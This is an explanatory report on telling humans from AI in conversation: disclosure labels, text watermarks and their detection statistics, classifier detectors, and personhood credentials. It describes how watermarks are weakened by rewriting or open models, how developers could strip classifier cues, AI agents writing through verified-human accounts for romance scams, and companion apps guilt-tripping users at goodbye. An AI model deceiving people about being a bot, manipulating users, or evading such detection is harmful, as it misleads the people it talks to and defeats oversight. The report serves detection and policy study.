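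A trial of the companion chatbot Replika offers some indirect support for disclosure laws. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), participants either chatted with Replika for three weeks or played games. According to a summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, but users who thought of it as more human-like reported that it had a larger effect on how they dealt with other people. A reminder that the companion is a bot might reduce that effect if it made the companion seem less human-like. The trial can't confirm this, because the researchers did not control how human-like each user found the companion.

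Under New York's three-hour interval, someone who chats for 20 minutes a day would see only the notice at the start, while someone who talks through the night would see several. The repeated reminders therefore go mainly to the heaviest users, who may need them most but may also include the isolated people Laestadius and Campos-Castillo worry about. The two want researchers to find out when a chatbot should give reminders and when it should hold them back, for example while a user is describing how lonely they feel.

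A reminder also does not tell users what a companion app is designed to do. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites an audit of six major companion apps, five of which used emotional manipulation when users said goodbye, such as making them feel guilty for leaving. These tactics kept people talking longer. A notice that the app is designed to prolong conversations would be more like the notice that halved persuasion in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, but its effect on companion users is unknown.

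### Speakers without a label

Labels can change how people see unlabelled content. Researchers first noticed this with warnings on disputed news. When only some stories carried a warning, readers found the others more credible, which researchers call the implied truth effect. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* notes that the effect persisted even when researchers explained how the labelling worked.

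The same thing happens with AI labels on images. In two experiments with 11,044 people, *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* found that labelling only some AI images in political news posts made unlabelled content seem more authentic.

Some of that extra trust is reasonable when most operators comply with a labelling rule. The trust is mistaken if people become more confident than the compliance rate justifies, or if they take a missing label as evidence of something else.

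The second mistake appeared in the experiment behind *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, in which 1,342 people judged whether claims shown with real or AI-generated images were true. The labels showed only where the images came from, but according to Ruhr University Bochum's *AI labels in practice*, participants tended to rely on whether there was a label when they judged the claim. They became less likely to believe true claims with labelled AI images and more likely to believe false claims with unlabelled human-made images.

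All this evidence comes from labelled content. No experiment appears to have tested whether labelling some bots makes other, unlabelled conversation partners seem more human. The effect could be weaker in conversation, where people can also judge the other party's replies. Nearly all of Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants recognised their chatbot without a label, although they had not first talked to a series of labelled ones. A well-disguised bot's replies would give people little help, so a missing label could have more influence.

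An experiment could test this by having one group talk to several labelled bots and another to the same bots without labels. Both groups would then judge unlabelled humans and disguised bots. If labels make every unlabelled speaker seem more human, the first group should mistake fewer humans for AI but also miss more bots. Their sensitivity (d′) would stay the same while their criterion (c) shifted towards "human".

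Someone who correctly concludes that an unlabelled speaker is human can still be deceived. Humans run many romance scams, and they would need no label. A victim who has learned to look for bot labels might trust a human scammer because there is no label.

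## Whether watermarks and software detectors can identify a bot in conversation

Software can sometimes recognise AI text or speech that people cannot. Watermark detectors look for a hidden pattern added by the AI's provider, while other detectors look for differences between how AI and people write or speak. Developers can set a watermark detector to flag humans very rarely, but it then needs more text than most chats contain, and few people have access to one. Other detectors work without the provider's help, but where bots are rare, even a very accurate one flags about as many humans as bots.

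### How a text watermark works

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every possible token a probability and picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. A watermark influences this pick.

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, 2023) proposed a simple way to watermark a bot's text. Suppose a support bot has written "Your refund should" and could continue with "arrive", "appear" or "reach".

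1. The software combines a secret key with the preceding text and uses the result to sort all tokens into a green list and a red list.
2. It makes the green tokens a little more probable. If "arrive" is green and the other two are red, the bot becomes more likely to write "arrive".
3. It sorts the tokens again for the next step. "Arrive" may be red in the next sentence, so readers don't see the bot favouring particular words.

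Anyone with the key can recreate the lists and count the green tokens. As *BiMark* (2025) explains, the green share of an unmarked text should be close to γ, the share of all tokens that are on the green list. The count then follows a binomial distribution, according to *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. For a text of T tokens, its average is γT and its standard deviation is √(Tγ(1 − γ)). A detector that finds g green tokens calculates how many standard deviations this is above the average:

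z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

If half of all tokens are green, 64 unmarked tokens contain 32 green ones on average, with a standard deviation of 4. A text with 48 green tokens (75%) is four standard deviations above that average (z = 4). About one in 30,000 unmarked passages scores that high, so a detector with this threshold hardly ever flags human writing.

A fainter watermark takes much more text to detect, because halving the surplus of green tokens quadruples the length required. The table converts these lengths into chat messages of 5.3 words (about seven tokens), the average length of human messages in Di Maio and colleagues' chat rooms.

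| Green tokens in the text | Tokens needed for z = 4 | Messages of 5.3 words |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 64 | 9 |
| 60% | 400 | 57 |
| 55% | 1,600 | 226 |

Even at these lengths, a detector would miss about half of the watermarked conversations, because the green share varies around its average and often falls just below the detection threshold.

In Yan and colleagues' study, groups of three exchanged about 35 messages in ten minutes, or roughly a dozen per member. A dozen messages of 5.3 words contain about 80 tokens, which is enough to detect the strongest watermark in the table but not the other two. A typical AI assistant might write 200 tokens in one answer. Watermarks are therefore easier to detect in long-winded bots, which people already recognise, than in bots instructed to write like a person in a hurry.

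A provider can strengthen the mark by favouring green tokens more, but the text gets worse if the model has to pass over better words. Some text can't carry a mark because there is only one right answer, such as when a support bot gives an order number or a shop's opening hours.

### The watermarks now in use

*Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) reports that Google has marked the text of its Gemini apps with a newer method, SynthID-Text, since 2024. Anthropic adopted a version of it for Claude in August 2026. OpenAI built a text watermark but announced in 2024 that it would not release it. InfoQ's (2026) survey of the providers' systems describes OpenAI's marks on images.

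*Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) describes how SynthID-Text chooses each token through a small tournament. In a version with two rounds, the software draws four candidates using the model's own probabilities, so a likely word can appear more than once. The key and the preceding tokens determine a value of 0 or 1 for each candidate in each round. The software compares the candidates in pairs, a 1 beats a 0, and ties are settled at random. The bot writes the candidate that wins the final round. A detector with the key can later recalculate the values of the tokens in a text and average them. The average is one half for unmarked text and higher for marked text.

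The winner still depends on random numbers, but these now come from the key. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The players notice no difference, but someone who knows pi could later work out from the list of moves that its digits produced them.

Nemecek and colleagues tested this by having two openly released models answer 500 questions with and without the watermark. They set the detector to flag 1% of unwatermarked passages, a much looser standard than z = 4. It caught 39% of watermarked passages at 200 tokens, and 56% or 59% at 400, depending on the model. At the message length in the table, 200 tokens is about 28 messages, so the detector would miss six in ten bots even after that many messages.

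The commercial detectors may do better. Nemecek and colleagues used a simple average, while Google also distributes a detector it trained for the task. Nobody outside Google or Anthropic knows how strongly either company marks its text. Anthropic warns in *How Claude marks AI-generated content* that very short passages may not carry a reliable signal.

People without the key can barely tell whether a model has a watermark. Desyatirikov tested for one by asking Claude models to copy a sentence ending in a number and then add one of four fruits. A watermark should have made the models favor the same fruit after certain numbers, whatever the rest of the sentence said. The first ten versions of the test found no sign of a watermark in Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic lists as watermarked.

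A redesigned test with 40-digit numbers did find an effect. Fable's preference for its favourite fruit varied by 57 percentage points depending on the last digit, compared with 7 and 12 points for two Claude models that Anthropic had not yet marked. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and refused more often with some digits than with others, so the result was inconclusive under the rules Desyatirikov had set in advance. By November Anthropic had marked the other two models. The effect rose from 12 to 47 points in one of them and remained absent in the other. An unmarked model from another developer also showed an effect as large as Fable's. A specialist using thousands of specially written prompts could conclude only that the effect in Fable was probably a watermark.

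### What the law requires providers to mark

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark synthetic text, audio, images and video in a machine-readable form and to make sure that others can detect it. A hidden mark does not satisfy the separate duty to tell people that they are talking to an AI. The marking duty took effect on 2 August 2026. Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, the only extension the EU's Digital Omnibus law granted under Article 50, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray.

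The marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026) note in *Watermarking* that the law also allows for cost, the state of the art and the limits of each kind of content. Short chat messages are an obvious case for such an allowance. In *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, a study for the European Commission, Puccetti (2026) found that no single method meets all of the law's requirements for text.

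Providers can show that they comply by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published on 10 June 2026. By 18 November, 103 organisations had signed its section on marking, according to the Commission's list. They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Parloa, which sells AI agents for call centres. xAI and DeepSeek are not on the list. The law still binds them if they offer their systems in the EU, but they must show that they comply in some other way.

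Signatories to the code must make detection possible through a public standard, software or a free online service, according to the press standards body IPTC. But the law firm PLMJ reports that the code restricts less reliable tools, such as watermark detectors for free-form text, to specialists. Anthropic therefore offers its detector to regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups, and to some companies that have to check their own Claude output. It does not offer the detector to customers who want to check whether a shop's chat agent is a bot.

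One argument for this restriction is that public access to the detector would let dishonest operators test their bots against it, and might lead people to treat a weak signal from six messages as proof. But the restriction means that the law's hidden marks don't directly help the person in the conversation.

Each provider also has its own key, so a detector for Claude can't recognise text from Gemini. According to ComplianceHub.Wiki, signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors interoperable. Puccetti suggests a central service that would send a text to every participating provider. If 20 providers each flagged 1% of unmarked texts, and their errors were independent, about 18% of human texts would set off at least one detector. The service would therefore need stricter thresholds than a single detector, which would require longer texts.

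Since August 2026, California's AI Transparency Act (Senate Bill 942 of 2024) has required developers of generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users to put hidden marks in images, video and audio, and to offer the public a free detection tool. The act does not cover text. A telephone bot's voice arguably counts as audio, but the tool checks only content that a user uploads or links to, so the listener would have to record the call first. California generally requires everyone on a confidential call to consent to being recorded.

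### What a watermark can prove about a conversation

A watermark shows that an AI probably helped to produce some text, but not that a bot is running the conversation. A support worker unsure of their English might ask Claude to translate each reply. Claude would then choose every word, so the customer would receive watermarked text from a human. Under the EU's rules, messages that a human properly reviews and sends need no notice, so a watermark alone does not establish a violation.

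The same problem would arise in a fraud investigation. A romance scam can last for weeks and produce thousands of tokens, which is plenty for a detector. But the gangs' human workers already use language models to help them write, so the watermark would be much the same whether a worker or an AI agent had sent the messages. The police could learn from it which company's model the gang had used, but not who had used it, because Anthropic's watermark carries no information about the customer.

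The lack of a watermark proves even less. Rewriting weakens a watermark, and Delbianco and colleagues describe strong watermarking as impossible against someone determined to remove it. An operator can also avoid watermarks by using an openly released model. SynthID-Text is part of the software that picks each token, and people who run a model on their own computers choose that software. Researchers have tried to train watermarks into the models themselves, but operators can retrain an open model. Watermarks therefore mostly identify bots whose operators use a major provider and don't try to evade detection.

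A watermark can also survive small changes to a text. Puccetti warns that someone could alter a watermarked message to say something harmful, and the detector would still attribute it to the provider's model. Anyone using a chat transcript as evidence therefore has to establish that nobody has edited it.

### Detectors that need no watermark

Yan and colleagues trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into classes, to recognise the AI agents in their groups. For each teammate, it used measures such as the share of function words, variety of vocabulary, tone and reply speed. Its AUC ("area under the curve") was 0.983, which means it had a 98.3% chance of giving a randomly chosen AI a higher score than a randomly chosen human. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. On the bell-curve model used for human judges, the classifier's AUC corresponds to a d′ of about 3.0, compared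 with 0.12 for the participants.

The classifier did just as well without data on reply speed, so the wording alone was enough to distinguish the AI agents from the humans. The participants therefore failed to use cues that were available in the wording.

A language model that has not been trained on labeled conversations is a poor substitute for a detector that has. The AI judges in Di Maio and colleagues' chat rooms scored 46.9%, compared with 72.1% for the humans, and called too many of the other AIs human. These judges ran on small models, and a newer model might do better. But greater general ability would not give it what Yan and colleagues' program had, a set of conversations labeled with the correct answers.

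That advantage may not last outside the experiment. The researchers trained the program on some groups and tested it on others, but all the groups contained agents with similar instructions, and all the humans were paid participants doing one of three tasks. The program may have learned to recognise these particular agents more than AI in general. Yan and colleagues warn that agents designed differently may leave different cues. A convincing test would involve training a classifier on several models, then trying it on a model, a task and instructions absent from its training data.

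Bots built to avoid detection are even harder to detect. The agents in this experiment were instructed to fool people but not adjusted to fool the classifier. The classifier's main cues are now public, so developers can try to remove them from their bots. A high score on existing bots is therefore weak evidence that the classifier will detect later ones. OpenAI withdrew its text classifier in 2023 because of low accuracy, according to Nemecek and colleagues.

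Nemecek and colleagues also cite research in which classifiers wrongly flagged non-native English writers' work as AI unusually often, because a limited vocabulary makes text more predictable. A watermark detector should not have this bias, because it looks for the key's pattern rather than a writing style.

Software was also better than people at recognising the recorded voices in Müller and Choong's game. On a call, though, the line removes some of the sound that such a program could use, and the program would need updating as new voices appear.

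If a telephone bot writes each reply and speech software reads it aloud, an investigator could also check a transcript for a text watermark. A bot that speaks for half the call at 150 words a minute produces about 100 tokens per minute of the call, so a call supplies text much faster than a chat. But transcription errors would weaken the watermark, and a system that generates speech directly may not carry a text watermark.

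### False alarms where bots are rare

Suppose that a platform checks 10,000 conversations, of which 1% involve a bot. Its detector catches 95% of the bots and wrongly flags 1% of the humans. It flags 95 of the 100 bots and 99 of the 9,900 humans, so slightly more than half of those it flags are human. In general, if b is the base rate of bots, h the hit rate and f the false alarm rate, the share of flagged interlocutors who are bots is

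bh / (bh + (1 − b)f)

This detector would be better than Yan and colleagues' classifier. Under the bell-curve model, a program with an AUC of 0.983 that wrongly flagged 1% of humans would catch about 75% of bots, but 57% of all those it flagged would be human.

The table shows how much the base rate matters. The people in it are Yan and colleagues' participants, and the watermark detector is the one Nemecek and colleagues tested on 200-token passages.

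| Share of interlocutors who are bots | Flagged by people: share who are bots | Flagged by the watermark detector | Flagged by the detector with 95% hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 28% | 49% |
| 10% | 11% | 81% | 91% |
| 50% | 53% | 98% | 99% |

A detector can look nearly perfect in an experiment, where there are usually about as many bots as humans, and still be wrong about half the accounts it flags on a dating site, where bots are rarer. The problem is worse for voices. The program in Müller and Choong's game was right 94.5% of the time. If it were equally accurate on real and fake voices, and one caller in 100 were a machine, about 85% of the callers it flagged would be human.

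With enough text, a watermark detector largely avoids this problem. At a threshold of z = 4, it would flag an average of about 0.3 of the 9,900 humans. Even if it caught only half of the 100 bots, 99% of those it flagged would be using an AI to write. Its makers can calculate its false alarm rate in advance, using the same math as for coin tosses, while the makers of a classifier have to measure theirs on real people, and again whenever the population changes.

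A person whose careful, formal English led a classifier to flag them as a bot will probably be flagged again on a second check, so running the classifier twice helps less than it would if its errors were independent. With independent errors, a second check of the 194 flagged interlocutors would leave about 90 bots and one human. The platform needs a different kind of evidence, such as how many people the account is answering at once.

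The harm from a false alarm depends on how the platform responds. A human moderator can review 194 flagged accounts and correct most of the errors. A platform that closes them automatically would remove 99 people along with 95 bots. OpenAI cited the number of wrongly flagged texts as one of its reasons for not releasing its watermark in 2024.

### Who can check a live conversation

The person in the conversation has the weakest tools. They can paste a chat into a commercial detector such as Pangram, but they would have to suspect a bot already, and they usually have little text to test. Yan and colleagues' classifier worked from complete ten-minute conversations, by which time a customer may have paid. On a phone call, the person would need an app that listens to the other party and gives a result before they have to make a decision. If the app mistook a human for a bot, the person might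 hang up on their own bank.

A platform can do more, because it sees everything an account writes. An account that sends 80 tokens to each of 100 people has written 8,000 tokens, enough to detect even the faintest watermark in the table above. However, Anthropic's list of eligible organisations does not mention platforms that want to check other people's messages, so platforms may have to rely on classifiers. Platforms also can't read end-to-end encrypted messages. A telephone company would have to analyse the sound of private calls, which many customers would consider worse than an undisclosed bot.

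Regulators are in the best position to use watermarks because they are eligible to use Anthropic's detector and can collect text through test purchases. Twenty conversations of 80 tokens each produce 1,600 tokens, though the detector should count stock phrases such as "Is there anything else I can help you with?" only once. Regulators would get this evidence after the conversations ended, so it could not warn other people during their own calls.

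## Whether people can prove that they are human

Watermark checks and other detection tools look for signs of a machine. Some researchers and companies instead want to give people a way to prove that they are human. Under a disclosure rule, people assume that whoever they are talking to is human unless a notice says otherwise. A site that asks for proof of humanity doesn't make that assumption about anyone without proof, so a fraudster gains nothing by leaving a bot unlabeled.

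"Unknown" does not mean "bot", because many humans will have no proof either. Suppose that a dating site has 1,000 profiles, that bots run 50 of them, and that no bot can get proof. If a is the share of humans who have proof and b is the share of bots among all profiles, the chance that a profile without proof is a bot is

b / (1 − a(1 − b))

| Humans who have proof | Humans without proof | Bots | Chance that a profile without proof is a bot |
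|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 855 | 50 | 5.5% |
| 50% | 475 | 50 | 9.5% |
| 90% | 95 | 50 | 34% |
| 99% | about 10 | 50 | 84% |

Even when nine out of ten humans have proof, about two-thirds of the profiles without it belong to humans.

### How a personhood credential works

A personhood credential is a digital token that shows its holder is a real and distinct person without revealing which person. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) sets out the general design, which draws on cryptography from the 1980s. The design requires that an issuer give each person at most one credential and that nobody be able to trace where that person uses it.

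Suppose that Nadia wants to join a dating site and a political forum, and both ask for a credential.

1. **Enrolment.** Nadia applies to an issuer, which could be a government, a charity or a company. She provides evidence that depends on somebody having been physically present at some point, such as a passport or an iris scan.
2. **The one-per-person check.** The issuer makes sure that she has not enrolled before. It can check whether anyone has already used her passport number or compare her iris with those of earlier applicants. Some issuers instead ask existing members to vouch for her. Vouching is good evidence that she exists but poor evidence that she has enrolled only once, since different groups of friends could vouch for her separately.
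3. **Issue.** Nadia's phone creates a private key, which stays on the phone, and a matching public key, which the issuer adds to its list of valid keys. The issuer can record that it has accepted her passport number without recording which key is hers.
4. **Presentation.** When the dating site asks for proof, her phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The statement here is that she holds a private key matching one of the public keys on the list.
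5. **The limit on accounts.** Her phone also combines her private key with the site's name to calculate a number, called a nullifier. The same key and site always give the same number, so the site notices if she tries to open a second account. If it bans her, she cannot come back with that credential.
6. **Unlinkability.** The political forum receives a different number. Neither number can be turned back into her key, so the two sites cannot discover that they have the same member, even if they compare records with each other and with the issuer.

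Credentials also expire or require holders to verify themselves again, which limits the use of stolen and borrowed ones. Adler and colleagues favour several competing issuers, so that no single government or company controls everyone's access. But someone who enrols with five issuers can open five accounts on a site that accepts all of them.

The design assumes that AI cannot pass as a person offline or break the cryptography. An issuer therefore needs a plan for replacing its particular cryptographic method if a person or an AI finds a weakness in it.

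### Building a credential on the EU's wallet

The EU is requiring every member state to offer residents a free digital identity wallet, an app that holds state-issued identity data. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) examines how people could use the wallet to prove that they are human, and the obstacles to doing so. If someone showed the same identity data to every site, the sites could use it to link that person's visits. EU rules also allow only registered organisations to request data from a wallet, and most websites will not want to register.

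Porcelli therefore puts one registered issuer between the wallet and the websites. The issuer checks Nadia's wallet and signs a limited number of tokens for her. Her browser disguises each token before the issuer signs it and removes the disguise afterwards, so the issuer cannot recognise the token later. This is a little like signing a sheet of paper through a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. Nadia's browser uses up one token each time it starts a session on a site. The token shows the site only that somebody with a state identity vouches for the browser.

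This version gives Nadia more privacy than Adler and colleagues' design, because a site cannot recognise her when she returns. For the same reason, the site cannot keep her out after a ban.

The limit per person doesn't work yet either. The issuer counts tokens against a pseudonym created by the wallet, but the current wallet design lets people get more tokens by deleting their pseudonym and creating another. The issuer could count tokens per identity document instead, but it would then have to recognise each person's document, which the design is otherwise meant to avoid. Phones can already produce a suitable zero-knowledge proof in under a second, though the EU's model wallet app doesn't enable this. The EU therefore has many parts of a personhood credential, but no reliable way to limit each person to one credential while hiding who they are.

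### What people can use in late 2026

The best-known proof of humanity is World ID, from a company that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded. (Adler also worked at OpenAI, but the 2024 paper says it endorses no particular system.) According to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026), people can verify themselves with a selfie, a government document or an iris scan at a device called an Orb. Each company that accepts World ID chooses which of these it requires, so what a World ID badge means depends on the company. EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026) reports that World reserves the name "Proof of Human" for people who have verified themselves at an Orb.

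World's own figures, published by its investor Eightco (2026) in July 2026, show that more than 39 million people had joined its network and that Orbs had verified more than 18 million of them. Members had used World ID about 475 million times since its launch three years earlier, an average of about 12 times each. In January 2025 World had announced 10 million verified people, according to Biometric Update's *World Network reaches 10 million ‘verified humans’ amid continued legal blocks*.

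Growth has been uneven across regions. Axios reports about 1.1 million users in North America, well under 1% of the population. Tinder is extending a trial of World ID from Japan to the United States. While so few people there have a World ID, not having one will be almost no evidence that a profile is fake.

An iris scan also identifies only the person who enrolled, who may not be the person holding the phone today. World has added a face check that runs on the phone. *BioBind* (2026) describes draft designs for a stronger check, which would tie a face match to both the credential and the website's request. In those designs, the matching software runs on a protected remote server that processes the raw image of the face.

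The EU's digital identity wallets were due by 24 December 2026. Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported in September that 24 of the 27 member states would miss the deadline. In December a Latvian official said that practically no country would meet it and expected a launch in the first half of 2027 (Daily Baltic, *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027*, 2026). The wallets will be optional, and because of the delay it will be some time before anyone can count how many people use them to prove that they are human.

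Platforms also run checks using a phone number, a payment card or a selfie with an identity document. Adler and colleagues consider all three weak because one person can obtain many phone numbers, fees deter poor users more than profitable fraudsters, and AI can produce convincing images for remote document checks. Porcelli cites Meta's estimate that about 10% of its monthly active users are duplicate accounts and 4% are false. A platform's verification badge shows only that an account passed that platform's check on a particular day.

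Telephone companies authenticate callers' numbers but don't check whether the callers are human. In the United States they use STIR/SHAKEN, in which the caller's telephone company attaches a digital signature to the call. The highest of its three ratings means that the company knows its customer and that the customer is allowed to use the number displayed. Calls from a bank's AI agent can get this rating as easily as calls from a bank employee, and so can calls from a fraudster who has rented a number in the ordinary way.

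Caller authentication can still help an honest bank employee whose voice a customer doubts. The customer mainly needs to know that the call comes from the bank, and a verified number is better evidence of that than a human voice. Hanging up and dialling the number on the back of the card is better still and requires no new technology.

| Route | What it shows | What it leaves open | Use in late 2026 |
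|---|---|---|---|
| World ID with an iris scan | Someone enrolled whose iris World had not seen before | Who or what uses the account now | More than 18 million people |
| EU digital wallet | A member state issued an identity to someone | Whether the person has several pseudonyms | Most countries late |
| Platform badge | The account passed the platform's check | Whether one person has many accounts | Varies by platform |
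| Caller authentication | A telephone company vouches for the number | Whether the speaker is human | Established in the United States |

### A verified profile with AI-written messages

On a dating site, Nadia matches with Tom, whose profile has a "verified human" badge. Tom enrolled honestly and holds one valid credential. He then connected his account to an AI agent. The agent now writes his messages, including one about how he felt when his father died.

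The badge is accurate. Tom exists, the site has given him only one account, and it can ban him. But Nadia will probably take "verified human" to mean that a human is writing to her. The wording "one real person controls this account" would be less reassuring but more accurate.

The site could ask Tom for a face scan before each message, but the scan would show only that he was in front of his phone, even if an AI wrote the message. Even a keyboard that certified every keystroke would also certify a message he had copied from an AI. Extra checks can make it more tedious for Tom to use AI, but none can prove where the words came from. Porcelli concedes that websites have the same problem, since a person may vouch for a page that a machine wrote.

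Adler and colleagues anticipated that someone could hand a verified account to an AI agent for a romance scam, but they argue that one account does much less damage than hundreds. They also suggest that a dating site could ban such delegation and look for signs of it, such as an account that is active at all hours. The site would then rely on behavioural detection again, though with fewer accounts to watch and a ban that is harder to evade.

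How much the limit helps depends on what each account can do. In interviews, Gressel and colleagues heard of a scam division of about 300 people. If they all enrolled with the same issuer, they would have 300 verified accounts on a site that allowed one per person. With an AI agent holding 200 conversations on every account, they could still court 60,000 people at once. A site that also capped each account at 20 open conversations would reduce this to 6,000, and most honest users would never notice the cap.

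People who speak through AI can also benefit from the distinction between being human and writing the words. Adler and colleagues describe a man who lost his fluent speech after a medical incident and now talks on the telephone through an AI version of his own voice. A detector would correctly classify the voice as artificial, but a company that filtered out AI callers would wrongly turn him away. A personhood credential would let him show that a person is behind the voice.

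### Signed identities for AI agents

An AI agent can also prove its identity to a website. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes a draft standard that lets a bot sign the requests it sends. The bot's operator publishes a public key at a web address. The bot signs each request with the matching private key and includes the address, and the website fetches the public key and checks the signature. A shopping agent can then build a reputation with a shop that an impostor cannot exploit by copying the agent's name.

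A valid signature proves that whoever signed the request holds a key published at that address, but not who operates the bot, whether it is harmless or whether anyone authorised what it is doing. Meunier and Major say the protocol "targets honest clients that want to be recognised across requests". An operator with a bad reputation can abandon one address and set up another.

An operator who wants to pass a bot off as human can more simply leave its requests unsigned. Ordinary browsers don't sign their requests either, so an unsigned bot looks like a human visitor. Porcelli cites an estimate that automated traffic made up more than 53% of web traffic in 2025. If half of that automated traffic were signed, bots would still send about 36% of the unsigned requests, including all those from bots whose operators wanted to hide them.

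The signature also goes to the website rather than to the person in the conversation, so it would not satisfy the EU's disclosure rule. When Marta's agent emails Henrik about a cello, he doesn't see a signature because he doesn't receive a web request.

World is trying to connect agents to verified people. Eightco (2026) describes World's AgentKit as a toolkit for proving that a verified, unique human operates an agent, and Singal (2026), in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*, reports that World has included agent verification in its tools for banks. Adler and colleagues argue that such proof could work even if it were voluntary, because people with good intentions would have their agents verified and others would then start to distrust unverified agents. The argument holds only if verification is cheap and common, and it applies only to agents that admit to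 being agents.

A personhood credential would tell Henrik that somebody stands behind the offer, but not whom to sue if the payment never arrived.

### Objections and the designers' replies

#### Exclusion

Adler and colleagues report that about 850 million people have no official identification and that 3.3 billion have no official digital identity for online transactions. Refugees may struggle to get or keep a credential, and older people may find repeated checks difficult. The designers reply that a choice of issuers would help, since an issuer that uses an iris scan would not need papers. They also suggest that sites ask for credentials only for extra features and leave the basic service open to everyone.

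That second suggestion will be hardest to maintain if credentials become widespread. In the dating example, a site that blocked everyone without proof would lose 855 humans when 10% of people had credentials, but only about ten when 99% did. Blocking would then seem to do the site little harm, although those ten people might have nowhere else to go.

#### Surveillance

An issuer has to examine each person's documents or body before it can promise that no one gets more than one credential. Adler and colleagues want issuers to keep as little of the information they collect as possible and to submit to audits. World's iris scans have led to legal challenges in several countries, even though a World ID reveals nothing about the user's iris to other people.

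Cryptography hides how people use a credential better than it hides that they have one. Under Porcelli's design, a state that ran the issuer would know which people had collected tokens and how often, but not which sites they had visited. Sites could still recognise visitors by their network address or browser, as they can today. A dishonest site could also use a credential check as a pretext to ask for a photograph of a passport, and many users would not know that the system never requires one.

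#### Loss of anonymity

A personhood credential does not reveal its holder's name, but people could speak less freely if they fear that it might. A hostile government could refuse credentials to dissidents or revoke the state documents that some credentials depend on. Readers might also dismiss anyone who spoke without a credential, including people with good reasons to avoid enrolling. Opponents of California's AB 410 also worried about anonymity, but they were objecting to a duty on bots, whereas credentials burden every human.

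The designers mainly reply that the likely alternative is worse, because websites overwhelmed by bots may demand full identity documents, which reveal far more. This argument is strong for a site that already checks passports but much weaker for a forum where people can now post without proving anything.

#### Borrowed credentials

People can sell or lend a credential. Porcelli notes that people rented out their keys from Idena, an earlier system that verified humans through tests everyone took at the same time. By 2010, people were also solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to keep bots out, for as little as a dollar per thousand.

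Porcelli replies that a limit of one account per site discourages lending, because anyone who rents out their account can no longer have one for themselves. That will deter people who use the site, but someone with no interest in online dating loses nothing by renting out a dating account. If one in 1,000 of the 18 million people whom Orbs have verified did so, the people renting those accounts could run 18,000 verified accounts on a single site.

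Frequent face checks would make it harder to lend a credential, because its owner would have to be available for each check. But honest users would also have to scan their faces repeatedly, so the best protection against borrowed credentials would take away some of the privacy that credentials are meant to preserve.
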